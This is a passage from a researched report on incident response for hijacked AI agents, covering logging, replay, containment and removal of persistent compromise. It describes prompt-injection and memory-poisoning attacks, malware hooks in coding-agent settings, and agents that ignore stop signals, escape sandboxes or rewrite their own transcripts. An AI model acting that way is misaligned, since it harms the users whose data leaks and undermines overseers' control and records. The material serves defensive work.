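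| Changes on other systems | The mail server, database or cloud service that made the change | Whether the action really happened |
| Settings and versions | The system that installs and updates the agent | What was running, and whether someone changed it |

The agent can still keep a transcript for its own use, and responders should save it. Differences between the transcript and the outside records are evidence of an error or tampering. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, and the customer may have only the last two kinds of record until the vendor cooperates.

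Moving a log off the host is usually more important than making it tamper-evident. In a tamper-evident log, each entry typically includes a fingerprint, or hash, of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* also anchors its records on a blockchain. It is designed partly for disputes in which one company's agent gave work to another's and an outside party has to verify the record without trusting either company. A hash can reveal that someone changed an entry after it was written, but not that the entry was false when the agent wrote it.

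### From a log to a line of code

Even a trustworthy log may not show how malicious content got into a program. In the GPT-Researcher case, the analyst concluded from the trajectory log that someone had probably poisoned the knowledge base. To find out which document was responsible, the analyst also needed the compromise entry point, which is the function call that first brought the malicious content into the program.

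The log described activities, such as researching a question, while the code consisted of function calls with uninformative names like "load". Cai and colleagues call this a semantic gap. The analyst used software to trace how data moved through the source code and found 1,895 calls that might have let in untrusted content. Matching the log's messages to the code that printed them reduced these to 1,518, which would still have taken hours to check by hand.

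Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to close the gap. It groups the program's functions by what they do, such as receiving outside input, planning and acting, recalling stored information, or assembling prompts. The analyst can then use those groups to ask questions about the program. In this case, asking whether stored information could flow into a prompt and from there into an action narrowed the suspect part of the program from 7,284 traced variables to 2,213.

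The analyst next chose a likely start and end point from the resulting diagram, and a second query returned four possible paths between them. The paths pointed to a single entry point, the call that loads a document from the knowledge base. If the program had logged which file it passed to that call, the user could delete the poisoned document. Otherwise, the developers would at least know where to add a log entry.

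Cai and colleagues investigated eight incidents in five applications this way and found the correct entry point each time. Five incidents took two queries, and the other three took four because their attacks had two phases. For comparison, they gave three existing code-analysis tools the correct entry point, so the tools only had to confirm the path from there to the harm. The tools succeeded in one of 24 attempts.

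The researchers ran these investigations with their own tool, so a responder new to it would probably do less well. Developers also have to prepare by labelling the functions that handle outside or stored information. GPT-Researcher needed labels on 41 of its 607 functions, a modest job that is better done before an incident than during one.

Origin's main limitation is that it is for fixed-workflow agents, because the source code of an open-ended agent such as OpenClaw can't show which tool brought in the malicious content. Origin still worked on the coding program SWE-agent, which includes a loop where the model chooses tools, because the entry point and the harmful effect were both outside that loop.

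Investigators of open-ended agents therefore depend much more on what the harness recorded during the incident. Finding the step responsible for a failure in an ordinary log is hard even for automated methods. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark of multi-agent failures on which the best of three early methods identified that step in only 14.2% of cases.

### Replaying an incident

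As with the planted support ticket, running an agent again may not reproduce the fault. *Chronicle* (2026) lists several causes: models can give different answers even at their least random setting, tools read external data that has since changed, and retries alter how many times a step runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) traces part of the variation in hosted models to rounding differences that depend on how the provider groups customers' requests for processing.

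Gruber and Hilgert warn that the files an agent leaves behind can also vary, even when the input is the same. If an examiner recreates an attack in a laboratory and it leaves a certain file, the absence of that file on the victim's machine doesn't prove that the attack failed there.

The solution is to record every response from the model and the tools, then replay the program with those responses. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that computes a hash of each request. During a replay, the system looks for a recorded request with the same hash and returns the stored response without calling the model. In strict mode, the replay fails if the program depends on something the log didn't capture, such as the current time, and the system identifies the step responsible.

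In tests on six recorded failures, Chronicle's replay of each failure matched the original in all 20 repetitions without calling a model. The tool can also run new code at one step while taking the rest from the record. For the $50,000 accounting agent, for instance, developers could replay the failed formatting call and check that the new version stops and alerts a person.

Such a replay reproduces only what the log contains, so if someone has altered the log, the replay will be false too. It also can't show whether the support agent would have sent the email without the planted ticket. Testing that means removing the ticket and running the model many times, because its answers may differ. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the originals, and doesn't claim to reproduce them exactly. It does report exact replays from a model run on local hardware,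 handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Organisations that run their own models can do the same.

### How long to keep records

The key practices include keeping an unusually large amount of evidence. National Law Review's list includes model weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the environments in which agents ran, network logs and reasoning traces, to the extent an investigation needs them. Operators should also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did. A company that rents a model can't save its weights, but it can record the exact version it used and ask the provider to preserve its own records.

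Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which may be too short. The TechRadar article reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. With 90-day retention, an organisation notified after 84 days would have six days to save the earliest records of the breach, and one notified after four months would already have lost them.

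US federal agencies must keep logs for longer. A White House budget office memorandum of May 2026 requires six months of searchable logs and 12 months of retrievable ones, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. These periods replaced 12 months of active storage and 18 months of "cold" storage. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the office had concluded that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use was neither practical nor affordable for most agencies. Every log must also have a synchronised timestamp, which matters because an agent can act on several systems within a second.

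The rules bind only federal agencies, but keeping logs for six months would have covered all three of those delays. CISA's accompanying guidance suggests limiting the cost by keeping recent logs where analysts can search them quickly, moving older ones to cheaper storage, and reserving unalterable storage for records that may be needed as evidence. NIST may update its general guide to log management to cover AI telemetry and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk.

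### Keeping prompts and protecting private data

The most useful agent records are often the most sensitive. A prompt may contain a customer's complaint, a medical question or a password that someone pasted in by mistake. In all 15 runs of Li and colleagues' tests, content that the agent fetched was still in its transcript after the task. This can help an investigator find a planted web page, but it could also leave a customer's file on a developer's laptop.

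Privacy rules commonly require organisations to collect only the personal data they need and delete it when they no longer need it. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these duties with the agencies' evidence practices before an incident. Companies also have to account for litigation holds, which require them to preserve material that may be relevant to a lawsuit.

When a prompt is too sensitive to store in full, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, suggests keeping either a hash of the text along with the time, user and model, or the text with personal details and secrets masked.

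Hashes and masked text both lose evidence. A hash lets an investigator confirm that the agent read a particular document only if someone still has an identical copy. If the agent read an instruction on a web page that the attacker has since changed, the hash can't reveal its wording. Masked text would usually preserve the instruction, but might omit the outside email address that links it to the agent's action. Software can reduce that loss by giving each address its own code and using that code wherever the address appears, so that investigators can match records without seeing the address.

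As a reasonable compromise, the organisation could encrypt the full text of prompts and retrieved documents, limit who can open it, and delete it after a set period unless someone declares an incident. It could keep the hashes, record numbers, tool names and receiving systems' logs for longer, since these contain much less personal data. The Isle of Man centre also recommends logging how much data each tool returned. That figure can help responders estimate the size of a leak after the text has been deleted.

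Organizations should keep full text long enough to discover and confirm agent incidents, and the cases above show that 90 days is not enough. Longer storage also gives an intruder more to steal, so the agent's account should not be able to read the archive. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could search it for other people's prompts.

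## Stopping a compromised agent

Responders often have to stop an agent before they have saved all the records they want. They can stop it in at least seven ways, from closing one session to suspending every similar agent, but most of these leave part of the compromise active.

Suppose a developer's coding agent has followed an instruction planted in a project file. It has started a background program on the laptop, given part of the work to a sub-agent and scheduled a task for the evening. It also holds tokens for the company's code repository and cloud account. The table lists response actions from narrowest to widest, based on ordinary response practice and the findings discussed below.

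| Action | What it stops | What it can leave running | Evidence it can destroy | Business cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | The model's choice of further steps | Background programs, scheduled tasks, valid tokens | Unsaved session state, or a whole temporary sandbox | Unfinished work |
| Disable a tool or connector | One route to a service | Other routes, such as a shell command | Little, if someone saves the old settings | One feature |
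| Stop processes and sub-agents | Programs on the host | Work queued elsewhere, valid tokens | Memory contents and open connections | Half-finished changes |
| Revoke credentials | New requests that use them | Accepted work, tokens created earlier, local programs | Sometimes the list of what a token could do | Anything else that shares the credential |
| Block outgoing traffic | Data leaving the host, and contact with a remote model | Local changes, copied tokens used elsewhere | Live connections | Every online service the host needs |
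| Isolate the host | Nearly all traffic in and out | Local programs, remote work, copied tokens | Little, unless someone restarts or wipes the machine | A person's laptop or a server |
| Suspend similar agents | Repetition or spread | Whatever those agents have already started | Depends on how the team suspends them | The whole service they provide |

Responders don't have to work down the table. For this agent, revoking the two tokens would probably prevent more harm than ending the session.

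### Asking an agent to stop

The simplest step is to tell the agent to stop, but it may ignore the instruction. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports tests of signals that a server can send to refuse an agent access or halt its work. Compliance varied strongly among five models from three vendors. To stop a running agent, the paper recommends killing its process and revoking its credentials. A hijacked agent may be even less likely to comply with a stop signal, because the text planted to hijack it could also tell it to ignore such signals.

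Closing the harness is more reliable because the model then receives no input and can't choose another step. But programs the harness started are separate processes and can keep running without it, and scheduled tasks can also survive. When Li and colleagues resumed a saved session in Claude Code, a scheduled task was still in place, although it did not run in the unattended mode they were testing.

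Disabling one tool may be enough to stop the support agent that emailed order histories to an outsider, but a coding agent that loses a tool can often reach the same service with a shell command.

It also matters where the team makes the change. In Li and colleagues' tests, all three coding agents could write to their own settings files in the permissive bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could also do so in a stricter mode. The tests didn't show whether the products adopted the altered settings. Responders can avoid relying on those files by disabling the connector at the service it connects to, which the agent's file tools can't reach.

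### Stop commands that leave a program running

Coding agents often run long jobs in the background and give each one a task number. Li and colleagues tested whether an agent could use that number to stop the job, with five runs for each product.

Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. The operating system had reassigned it to init, the process that becomes the parent of programs whose original parent has exited. A responder who looked only at the programs listed under Claude Code would miss it. Codex CLI stopped its task correctly by sending an interrupt, the equivalent of pressing Ctrl-C, to the task's terminal session.

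Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. Its process IDs also identified the shell that had launched a program rather than the program itself. A responder who used that ID to kill the process might stop only the shell and leave the program running.

These results apply to particular versions, and the products may have changed since Li and colleagues notified the vendors. With any version, the safer method is to stop processes through the operating system and then check its process list, searching by user, start time and command as well as by parent. If the agent runs in its own container, stopping the container ends every process inside it.

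Sub-agents need the same attention as the main agent. In all 45 runs, across three permission modes in each of the three products, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. These products did not reduce a sub-agent's permissions to match a small job. The experiment did not measure whether sub-agents keep running after their parents stop, so responders should look for each one separately.

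### Work that has left the machine

A task can also continue on somebody else's computer. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then gets confirmation that the task was cancelled, revokes the token that started it and sees the local process exit. The queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still act on the reservation. If the reservation held money for a payment, the payment could still go out.

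All three of the operator's observations were true, but none of them accounted for the message in the queue. The cancellation message meant that a service had accepted or attempted the request. The process exit meant that one program had ended, and the revocation meant that the issuer would no longer accept one token.

Cancellation is cooperative in both the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. A client can ask a remote service to cancel a task, but neither protocol guarantees that all the underlying work will stop.

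Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing the task's authority centrally and then adding a "fence" at every service that could still complete part of the work. The fence checks whether that authority is still valid at the moment of the final action. In their test programs, late work went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that withdrew authority without a fence. The two runs that combined withdrawal with a fence blocked it, as did runs involving a restart and an outdated process. The suite had 17 test cases and used no outside providers, so it supports the logic but doesn't show how real services would behave.

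Most companies can't add fences during an incident, but they can use the proposal's three categories and record each task as stopped, still active, or unknown. A timeout is not enough reason to change a task from "unknown" to "stopped". For the coding agent, responders would list each service it had contacted and mark the agent's work there as stopped only after checking that service's own queue or job list.

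### Why a key has to be cancelled at its issuer

Deleting a key from the laptop leaves every other copy valid. Only the issuer can cancel all the copies, as with the keys leaked from OpenCode, because the services that accept the key rely on the issuer to determine whether it is still valid. For the coding agent, responders would have to cancel one token with the code-hosting service and the other with the cloud provider.

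Revocation can also leave some access in place. Zhu and Wang point out that a token may already have been used to create another token or start a job that never checks it again. A service may also cache an earlier approval for a while. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, adds that a revocation may not reach a disconnected task immediately. It recommends short-lived permissions for high-risk actions, with an online check when the agent uses them. An organisation has to set these up in advance, but they limit how long a missed token remains dangerous.

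In its informal instructions for responding to suspicious activity in AI systems, Google Cloud recommends that customers disable a suspect service account and its keys, and delete the account only when they are confident that this is safe. A tool shows when each account and key was last used. Disabling first is sensible because the team can reverse it if the account turns out to support something essential.

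The instructions for a compromised agent identity are more drastic, because the customer has to delete the identity's Agent Runtime instance (the running copy of the agent on Google's service) to remove it. This would presumably also delete any state that existed only in that instance. Google separately recommends backing up the logs of affected resources. A responder should do that and export any sessions before deleting the instance.

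When data is leaving, Google recommends revoking the suspect account's roles until the investigation is over and putting restrictive access policies on the affected data. Customers can also set up a perimeter around databases and storage so that nobody can transfer data to projects outside it. Restrictions on the data are especially useful when a team doesn't know every credential the agent holds, because they apply whichever one it uses. Google warns that all these steps may affect operations and advises customers to investigate first.

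### What network isolation can and can't do

Blocking a host's outgoing traffic also stops many agents from choosing new steps, because their models run at an outside provider that the harness can no longer reach. Scripts that the agent has already written and started will keep running, and so will an agent whose model runs on the same machine. A partial block may leave the connection to the model provider open as a way out, since most companies have to allow it in normal use.

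Full isolation goes further by cutting the machine off from everything except the responders' own tools. This protects other machines on the company's network well and preserves the evidence while the power stays on. It doesn't stop someone from using a token they have already copied, because the cloud provider accepts the token without contacting the isolated machine.

This is why participants in NIST's May workshop discussed containment based on an agent's authorisation. According to ExecutiveGov, the resulting report names "authorization-scoped containment" as one of the areas that need more attention. Under this approach, the team removes the agent's permissions in each service, regardless of where the requests come from. To do this, the team needs a list of those permissions.

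Isolating only the agent's sandbox may also not be enough. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, a commentary by a security researcher, refers to seven case studies in which popular coding tools escaped their sandboxes through trusted software outside them. Even after the agent is stopped, the developer's editor may run a file the agent wrote, so responders should tell the developer not to open or build the project until someone has checked it.

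### When a vendor runs the agent

Many companies use agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers. These companies can't kill the agent's process or isolate its host, but they usually control the agent's access to their own systems.

The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 shows why that access matters. Drift was Salesloft's AI sales chat agent, and companies had connected it to their customer records in Salesforce. According to Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, attackers used the stolen tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations, then searched that data for more credentials. Isolating computers at those organisations would not have stopped the theft, because the attackers accessed Salesforce directly with valid tokens.

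A customer in this position should revoke the vendor's grant in its own systems, disable any account it created for the agent, and replace every secret it gave the vendor. It should also replace any passwords and keys in the records the agent could read. Kovalsky works for the security company Netskope, which has an interest in stressing excessive access, but the second round of searching supports the point regardless of that interest.

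Customers can't rely on the vendor to do all this. TechRadar notes that the agencies, in their key practices, tell an operator to revoke credentials "under the organization's control". A customer controls any grant it has issued in its own Salesforce or Microsoft account, so the customer has to cancel it.

Only the vendor can end the run, search its servers for copied tokens and save the agent's step-by-step record. The customer should ask for all three at once. Without waiting for an answer, it should note what its own grant allowed, export its own audit logs and then revoke the grant. Revoking it stops the agent from working for everyone in the company, including people who had nothing to do with the incident.

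### Cancelling a parent's authority

Finding every sub-agent by hand is slow, so several research groups have proposed linking each sub-agent's permissions to its parent's. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a security layer that gives each agent a signed identity card. When an agent creates a sub-agent, the layer issues the sub-agent a card with narrower permissions and an expiry no later than the parent's. Cancelling the parent's card cancels the cards of all its descendants in one operation.

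For the coding agent, a responder would cancel one card and the sub-agent would lose its authority too, even if nobody knew the sub-agent existed. *DelegateGuard* (2026) uses the same rule because a worker may start its job after someone has cancelled the task that created it. The system checks every ancestor before allowing an action, so it refuses the late worker's action.

Zou and colleagues present an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, but they list no experiment among their contributions, so cascading revocation in AgentKernel remains untested. They acknowledge that it works only if the agent has no other way to reach its tools. If the coding agent found a cloud key in a configuration file, cancelling the agent's identity card would leave that key valid.

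Others object that cancelling a whole family of agents stops too much. *VERA* (2026) argues that a revocation should name the one delegation being withdrawn, and that an agent with another valid source of authority should stay active. Zhu and Wang similarly argue that if responders delete a worker because one of the two tasks it serves is compromised, they also stop its legitimate work for the other.

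That objection is strong for routine changes, such as an employee leaving a project. It is weaker during a hijack, because a worker can have a valid second authorisation and still be following text from the compromised parent. Responders would do better to suspend all the descendants first, check what the parent had sent them, and then restore those with independent authority.

### Similar agents and automatic shutdown

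NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend both actions in their October key practices. According to National Law Review, the advice is to automatically shut down the affected trajectories (the runs in which the agent misbehaved) and pause similar agents. Operators should also revoke any credentials the agents accessed. The agencies want operators to build ways to block, contain or terminate agent activity quickly beforehand.

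According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want operators to have shutdown policies for bad behaviour, control failures, and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering. A highly capable agent running without a monitor could do a great deal before anyone noticed, and there might be no reliable record of what it did. Operators should confirm that the shutdown mechanisms work before restarting anything.

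An ordinary company may not want to follow all of this advice. A customer-service agent that shuts down whenever its logging fails could be unavailable several times a month. A reasonable compromise is to let it keep answering questions while logging is down, but block refunds and outgoing email.

Which agents count as "similar" depends on the suspected cause. In a control incident, they are agents with the same model and set-up as the compromised agent. In a hijack, the more urgent ones are those that read the same planted text, share the compromised agent's memory or have received its messages, whatever model they use.

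*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) shows how an infection that would die out within each class of agent can keep spreading through messages between classes. In its example with two classes, each infected agent passes a malicious instruction to fewer than one other agent in its own class, on average. With messages between the classes, the overall growth factor is 1.092 per generation, so 100 infected agents would become roughly 240 after ten generations. Isolation and controls on lasting state reduce the factor to 0.381, and 100 infected agents would shrink to about six after three generations. The inputs are invented, so the example can't predict how fast a real attack would spread, but it does show that a team pausing only one class of agent could leave the link that keeps the spread going.

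Automatic shutdown can be fast and precise if every agent has its own identity. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers had a group of agents attack a test server and planted a decoy credential that no legitimate user needed. The server revoked three agents' access the first time each used the decoy, 39 to 59 seconds after serving it. It then refused 58 further requests from them, while the other agents kept their access.

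The same system also cut off a legitimate agent, which had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy it had found instead. The attackers' attempts to export data all went to an address that didn't exist, so the absence of stolen data is little evidence of how well the defence worked. The experiment supports automatic revocation for agents that a company can tolerate interrupting by mistake.

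### Deciding in advance what to stop

In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) warned the NIST workshop that containment sometimes does more damage than the attacker. Killing an agent can corrupt data in systems that depend on it. Isolating a vector store, a database that agents search for relevant text, can take a live service offline. Saul's team often finds Amazon Web Services customers improvising their response. The slides give no case counts, so it is unclear how often containment causes this kind of damage.

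Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each AI component. The tree sets out what the component does for the business, how to contain it, how each option would affect the business and who can accept those effects. The options include revoking access, disabling the component, isolating it, restoring an earlier version and switching to a fallback. Security staff, machine-learning engineers and business owners should test the tree together.

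For the support agent, the first option might be to remove its ability to email outsiders. A shift supervisor could approve this because customers would only wait longer for some replies. Suspending the agent would send every ticket to human staff, so the head of support might have to agree. Disabling its database account could require more senior approval, because it might also stop the website's refund page if both use the same account. A rehearsal could help the team discover the shared account before an attack.

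Saul also wants an inventory of the identities that each AI system creates, including service accounts, keys, tokens and the trust between agents. Each should have a human owner and a tested procedure for revoking it. Without an inventory, a team can't find everything it has to revoke or predict what revoking it will break.

Advance approval also saves time. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. Roth was discussing attackers who use AI agents, but the delay is the same when the agent is the company's own. The runaway accounting agent made its 15,000 calls in less than an hour. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA wants organisations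 to designate people with authority to contain an attack.

### A defensible order of actions

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends containing a compromised agent by revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queues and taking snapshots of sandboxes. The following sequence extends that list with the findings above, for an agent on a host that the company controls.

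1. Copy the small records that are easiest to lose. These are the transcript, any log in a temporary folder, the process list, and the names and permissions of the agent's tokens. A script written beforehand could do this in seconds.
2. Revoke or disable the agent's credentials at the services that accept them. Start with those that allow payments, deletions or messages to outsiders.
3. Block the host's outgoing traffic, or isolate it, and leave it switched on. Freeze the agent's queues and scheduled tasks, including those on other systems.
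4. Pause its sub-agents and any agents that share its memory, messages or sources.
5. Capture the larger evidence, including the host's memory and disk, the agent's settings and notes, and the documents it had retrieved. Pausing a virtual machine preserves its memory, while shutting it down does not.
6. Stop the remaining processes through the operating system, then check the process list and each outside service for work that is still active.

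Responders revoke credentials before the full capture because doing so leaves the host's disk and memory almost untouched. They can usually carry out steps 2 and 3 quickly without losing much evidence. Killing processes, restarting machines and deleting instances can destroy important evidence, but most of these actions can wait until the agent has lost its access.

If an agent is causing continuing harm that nobody can reverse, such as deleting backups, paying an outsider or sending customer data away, responders should cut off its access immediately, even if they lose some records. They should do the same if it is spreading instructions to other agents. If they can't quickly find which credential is involved, isolating the host or killing the process is better than letting the damage continue.

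A team has more time if the agent has finished its harmful action and can't repeat it, or if it can only read data that it can't send anywhere. Even then, leaving the agent running to gather more evidence is risky, because some coding agents can rewrite their own transcripts and the team could lose the records it was trying to save. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* advises collecting an agent's records before further changes obscure what it did.

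Responders should write down the time and reason for each step, including any evidence capture they skipped. An investigator who later finds a gap in the records can then tell whether the attacker or the responders caused it. The clean-up team can also use these notes to see which processes, tokens and queues nobody has yet confirmed as stopped.

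## Removing what was left behind and returning to service

Stopping an agent doesn't remove anything that could restart the compromise. Responders have to search the usual places on the host, such as services and scheduled jobs, as well as the settings, notes and databases that the agent loads as it works. In one large real-world attack, the attackers hid malware in an agent's settings.

### Malware in an agent's start-up settings

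On 19 May 2026, an attacker used a stolen account on npm, a registry that JavaScript developers install packages from, to publish malicious versions of hundreds of packages within a couple of hours. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) counts 317 packages, including a charting component with 3.8 million downloads a month. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits @antv Ecosystem, 639 Compromised npm Package Versions* (2026) counts 323. OpenSourceMalware (2026) found six malicious packages on a second account, which probably explains the difference.

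Installing one of these packages also ran the attacker's program, which searched the computer for passwords and keys. SafeDep decrypted the program and found that it added a start-up hook to the settings of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. A start-up hook is a command that the harness runs automatically when a session begins. Developers use these hooks for routine tasks, but this one relaunched the malware each time.

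The harness runs the hook regardless of what the model does. Clearing the conversation or switching to another model would not have removed the hook, and starting a fresh session would have run it again. Phoenix Security (2026) warns that reverting to a safe version of the package also leaves the malware's hiding places intact.

According to SafeDep, the program searched the disk for the two agents' other settings files and added the hook to each one, except on Macs with Apple's own processors. It added a task that ran whenever someone opened the project folder in the VS Code editor. It also installed a background service named "kitty-monitor" that checked GitHub every hour for commands signed by the attacker, and it used stolen GitHub tokens to commit the hook to other repositories. A developer who wiped a laptop and then downloaded the project again could therefore bring the hook back.

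The attacker hid ordinary malware in several places, including the agent, and did not need a prompt injection to do it. A host team might find the background service but never open the agent's settings, and an agent team might check the settings but miss the service.

### Clean-up advice with gaps

Microsoft (2026) analysed the same file as SafeDep, since both give the same fingerprint for it. Microsoft recommends checking which packages a company has installed, replacing exposed credentials and looking for unexpected repositories, but it doesn't mention the start-up hook. Socket doesn't describe the hook either. SafeDep tells developers to look for the hook, the editor task and the background service. However, its list of immediate actions leaves out the copies of the malware that SafeDep reports the program stored in the agents' folders in the user's home directory.

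The two companies also disagree about which machines were at risk. Microsoft reports that the program exits immediately unless it is running on Linux in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build service. SafeDep describes code for infecting developers' computers, including Windows machines and some Macs. Microsoft's page includes a search for the background program's connections from company devices, which would make little sense if the program never ran outside the build service. Responders don't need to settle the disagreement, because checking a settings file takes only a few minutes.

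SafeDep learned about the hook by reading the malware's code and doesn't report how many machines had it. The case shows that an attacker built this technique into malware and released it widely, but not how often the technique worked. The theft did work, as Microsoft had seen more than 2,200 public repositories that the malware created under victims' accounts to hold stolen data.

Microsoft reports that GitHub removed 640 malicious packages and cancelled 61,274 npm tokens. That prevented further installations and misuse of those tokens, but it could not remove the hook from a computer that already had it.

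This malware may also call for an exception to the usual advice to revoke credentials first. A second background program checked stolen GitHub tokens every minute. SafeDep found a command to delete the user's files and a threat to destroy the owner's computer if anyone invalidated the token. SafeDep suspects a dead man's switch but has not confirmed one. A team that finds this program would be wise to stop it and copy the disk before revoking the token, if that takes only minutes.

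### Where to look

The table lists the places where a compromise can survive. The inspection and rebuilding steps are inferences from how each place works, and the last column separates what attackers have done from what researchers have demonstrated.

| Place | What to look for | How to rebuild it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and instruction files | Standing rules or outside addresses that nobody on the team wrote | Start empty and add back only notes that a person has reviewed | Tests |
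| Start-up hooks and other settings | Commands that run automatically, in each project and in the user's home folder | Replace with a reviewed copy | Real attack |
| Skills and plugins | Packages or updates that nobody approved | Reinstall approved versions | Malicious skills in circulation |
| Tool-server settings | Unknown servers, or tool descriptions that have changed | Register each server again after reviewing it | Tests |
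| Scheduled tasks | Jobs in the agent's own scheduler as well as the host's | Delete them all and recreate those with a known owner | Tests |
| Saved transcripts | Entries that conflict with records from other systems | Archive them and start a new session | Tests |
| Knowledge bases | Documents added or changed since the last trusted date | Remove suspect documents and rebuild the search index | Tests |
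| Code repositories | Hooks, editor tasks and build workflows, on every branch | Return to a reviewed version | Real attack |
| The host | Unknown services, start-up programs and accounts | Reinstall if the attacker's code ran there | Real attack |
| Model files, if self-hosted | Weights or add-ons that don't match the published version | Download again from a verified source | Tests |

Responders should read these files in a plain text viewer, preferably on another machine. Opening a suspect project in the agent or in VS Code could have set off Mini Shai-Hulud again.

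Some places need to be checked again after the obvious fix. Li and colleagues point out that removing a skill doesn't remove the notes or settings it wrote. The operator of a tool server can also change a tool's description after a company has approved it. A knowledge base entry is suspicious if its text describes it as relevant to every task, because the agent will keep retrieving it.

Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step of an attack separately, so that readers don't mistake a laboratory result for a real incident. The paper examines a scenario called "Order 66", after the Star Wars films, in which a popular skill or shared memory carries a hidden instruction to many agents and a later message triggers it in all of them at once. Researchers have demonstrated the parts separately, and some parts have appeared in real incidents. But Matsuoka found no public case of the whole sequence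 in evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026. Responders therefore have good reason to check every store an agent loads, but much less reason to assume that many agents already carry a hidden instruction waiting to be triggered.

### Instructions that wait in memory

A malicious line in a memory file can be harder to recognise than a command in a settings file, because it may look like something the user asked for. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) measured how often agents saved such a line from a document and followed it in a later session.

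The researchers took 30 quiz questions and added text asking the agent to remember one of four rules. Each rule would leak private information during a different kind of task. One made the agent invite an outside account to every calendar event it created. Pairing every question with every rule gave 120 texts, and the researchers produced each as plain text, an image and a PDF, for a total of 360 documents.

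Huang and colleagues tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, each with two DeepSeek models and one Qwen model. In the first session, the user asked the agent to answer the quiz question. In a later session, the user made an ordinary, non-malicious request, such as scheduling a meeting.

| Average result over three models | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Saved the rule to memory | 66.9% | 73.7% |
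| Leaked information in the first session | 32.0% | 61.0% |
| Leaked information in a later session | 81.7% | 55.5% |

The last row apparently covers only agents that already had the rule in memory, because its figure for Claude Code is higher than the share that saved the rule. If so, roughly 55% of documents would eventually cause a leak on Claude Code and 41% on OpenClaw.

Claude Code running Qwen3-Max leaked information in 6.4% of first sessions, when it read the document, and in 70.0% of later ones. A team that examined only the first session would usually have found no leak.

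The rules didn't reliably fade with use. Huang and colleagues gave agents running one of the DeepSeek models five harmless tasks before the one that triggered the rule. Claude Code still followed the calendar rule 93.3% of the time, compared with 96.7% when it went straight to the triggering task. Some other rules weakened considerably. For instance, the rate at which OpenClaw followed the rule to copy emails to an outside account fell from 36.7% to 10.0%.

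The researchers also tested a defence that placed a reminder before and after the user's request. It told the agent not to save rules from documents, or disclose information because of a saved rule, without the user's explicit confirmation. In the calendar scenario, this nearly stopped agents from saving rules they found in images and PDFs. Once a rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference, and both agents still leaked information in 96.7% of later sessions. A product team that responds to a poisoned memory by improving the prompt would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

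The exact rates may not apply to a company's own agent. The workspace was a simulation built from data files, and the researchers did not run Claude Code with Anthropic's models. But all six combinations of agent and model saved the rule more than 60% of the time, so the finding doesn't depend on one weak model.

### Deleted notes and resumed sessions

Deleting a bad note may not remove every copy of it. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all loaded their saved notes at the start of the next session. If the note was in the user's own memory file, the agent loaded it in every project. After the researchers deleted the file, the note's text was still in the transcript of the session that created it. Li and colleagues add that copies may also remain in summaries, search indexes and backups, and that nothing tracks them.

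The copy in the transcript matters because the harness reloads the transcript when someone resumes the session. In Li and colleagues' tests of resumed sessions, all three products loaded correctly formatted forged records as if the user had typed them, in 24 out of 24 runs. They ignored records in the wrong format in all 18 control runs, so they evidently checked a record's format but not who had written it.

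To plant such a record, an attacker would need write access to the user's files, which a hijacked coding agent often has. The tests used harmless text and didn't measure whether a model would obey a malicious entry. Still, resuming the session in which an agent was hijacked is an unnecessary risk. A team can archive the transcript as evidence, start a new session and give the agent a short summary written by a person.

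Resuming a session can also undo part of the containment. Li and colleagues found that the scheduled task survived in Claude Code, and that none of the three products kept the permission mode from the earlier session. If responders had put the agent in a restricted mode, they would have to set it again.

Built-in undo features have limits too. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code can rewind a conversation and the code changes made during it. But according to its documentation, it doesn't undo changes made by shell commands or most changes made by sub-agents, and it doesn't restore files reached through symbolic links. Rewinding could therefore return the conversation to a point before the hijack but leave a file the attacker wanted on the disk.

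### Rebuilding from a protected source

Matsuoka argues that recovery has to cover every store that persists between sessions. Deleting the email that set off an attack doesn't remove an instruction already in the agent's memory, and replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious skill. Restoring a backup might bring back the planted instruction if the agent's account could change that backup. Responders should rebuild each store from a copy that could never be changed by the agent or with its credentials.

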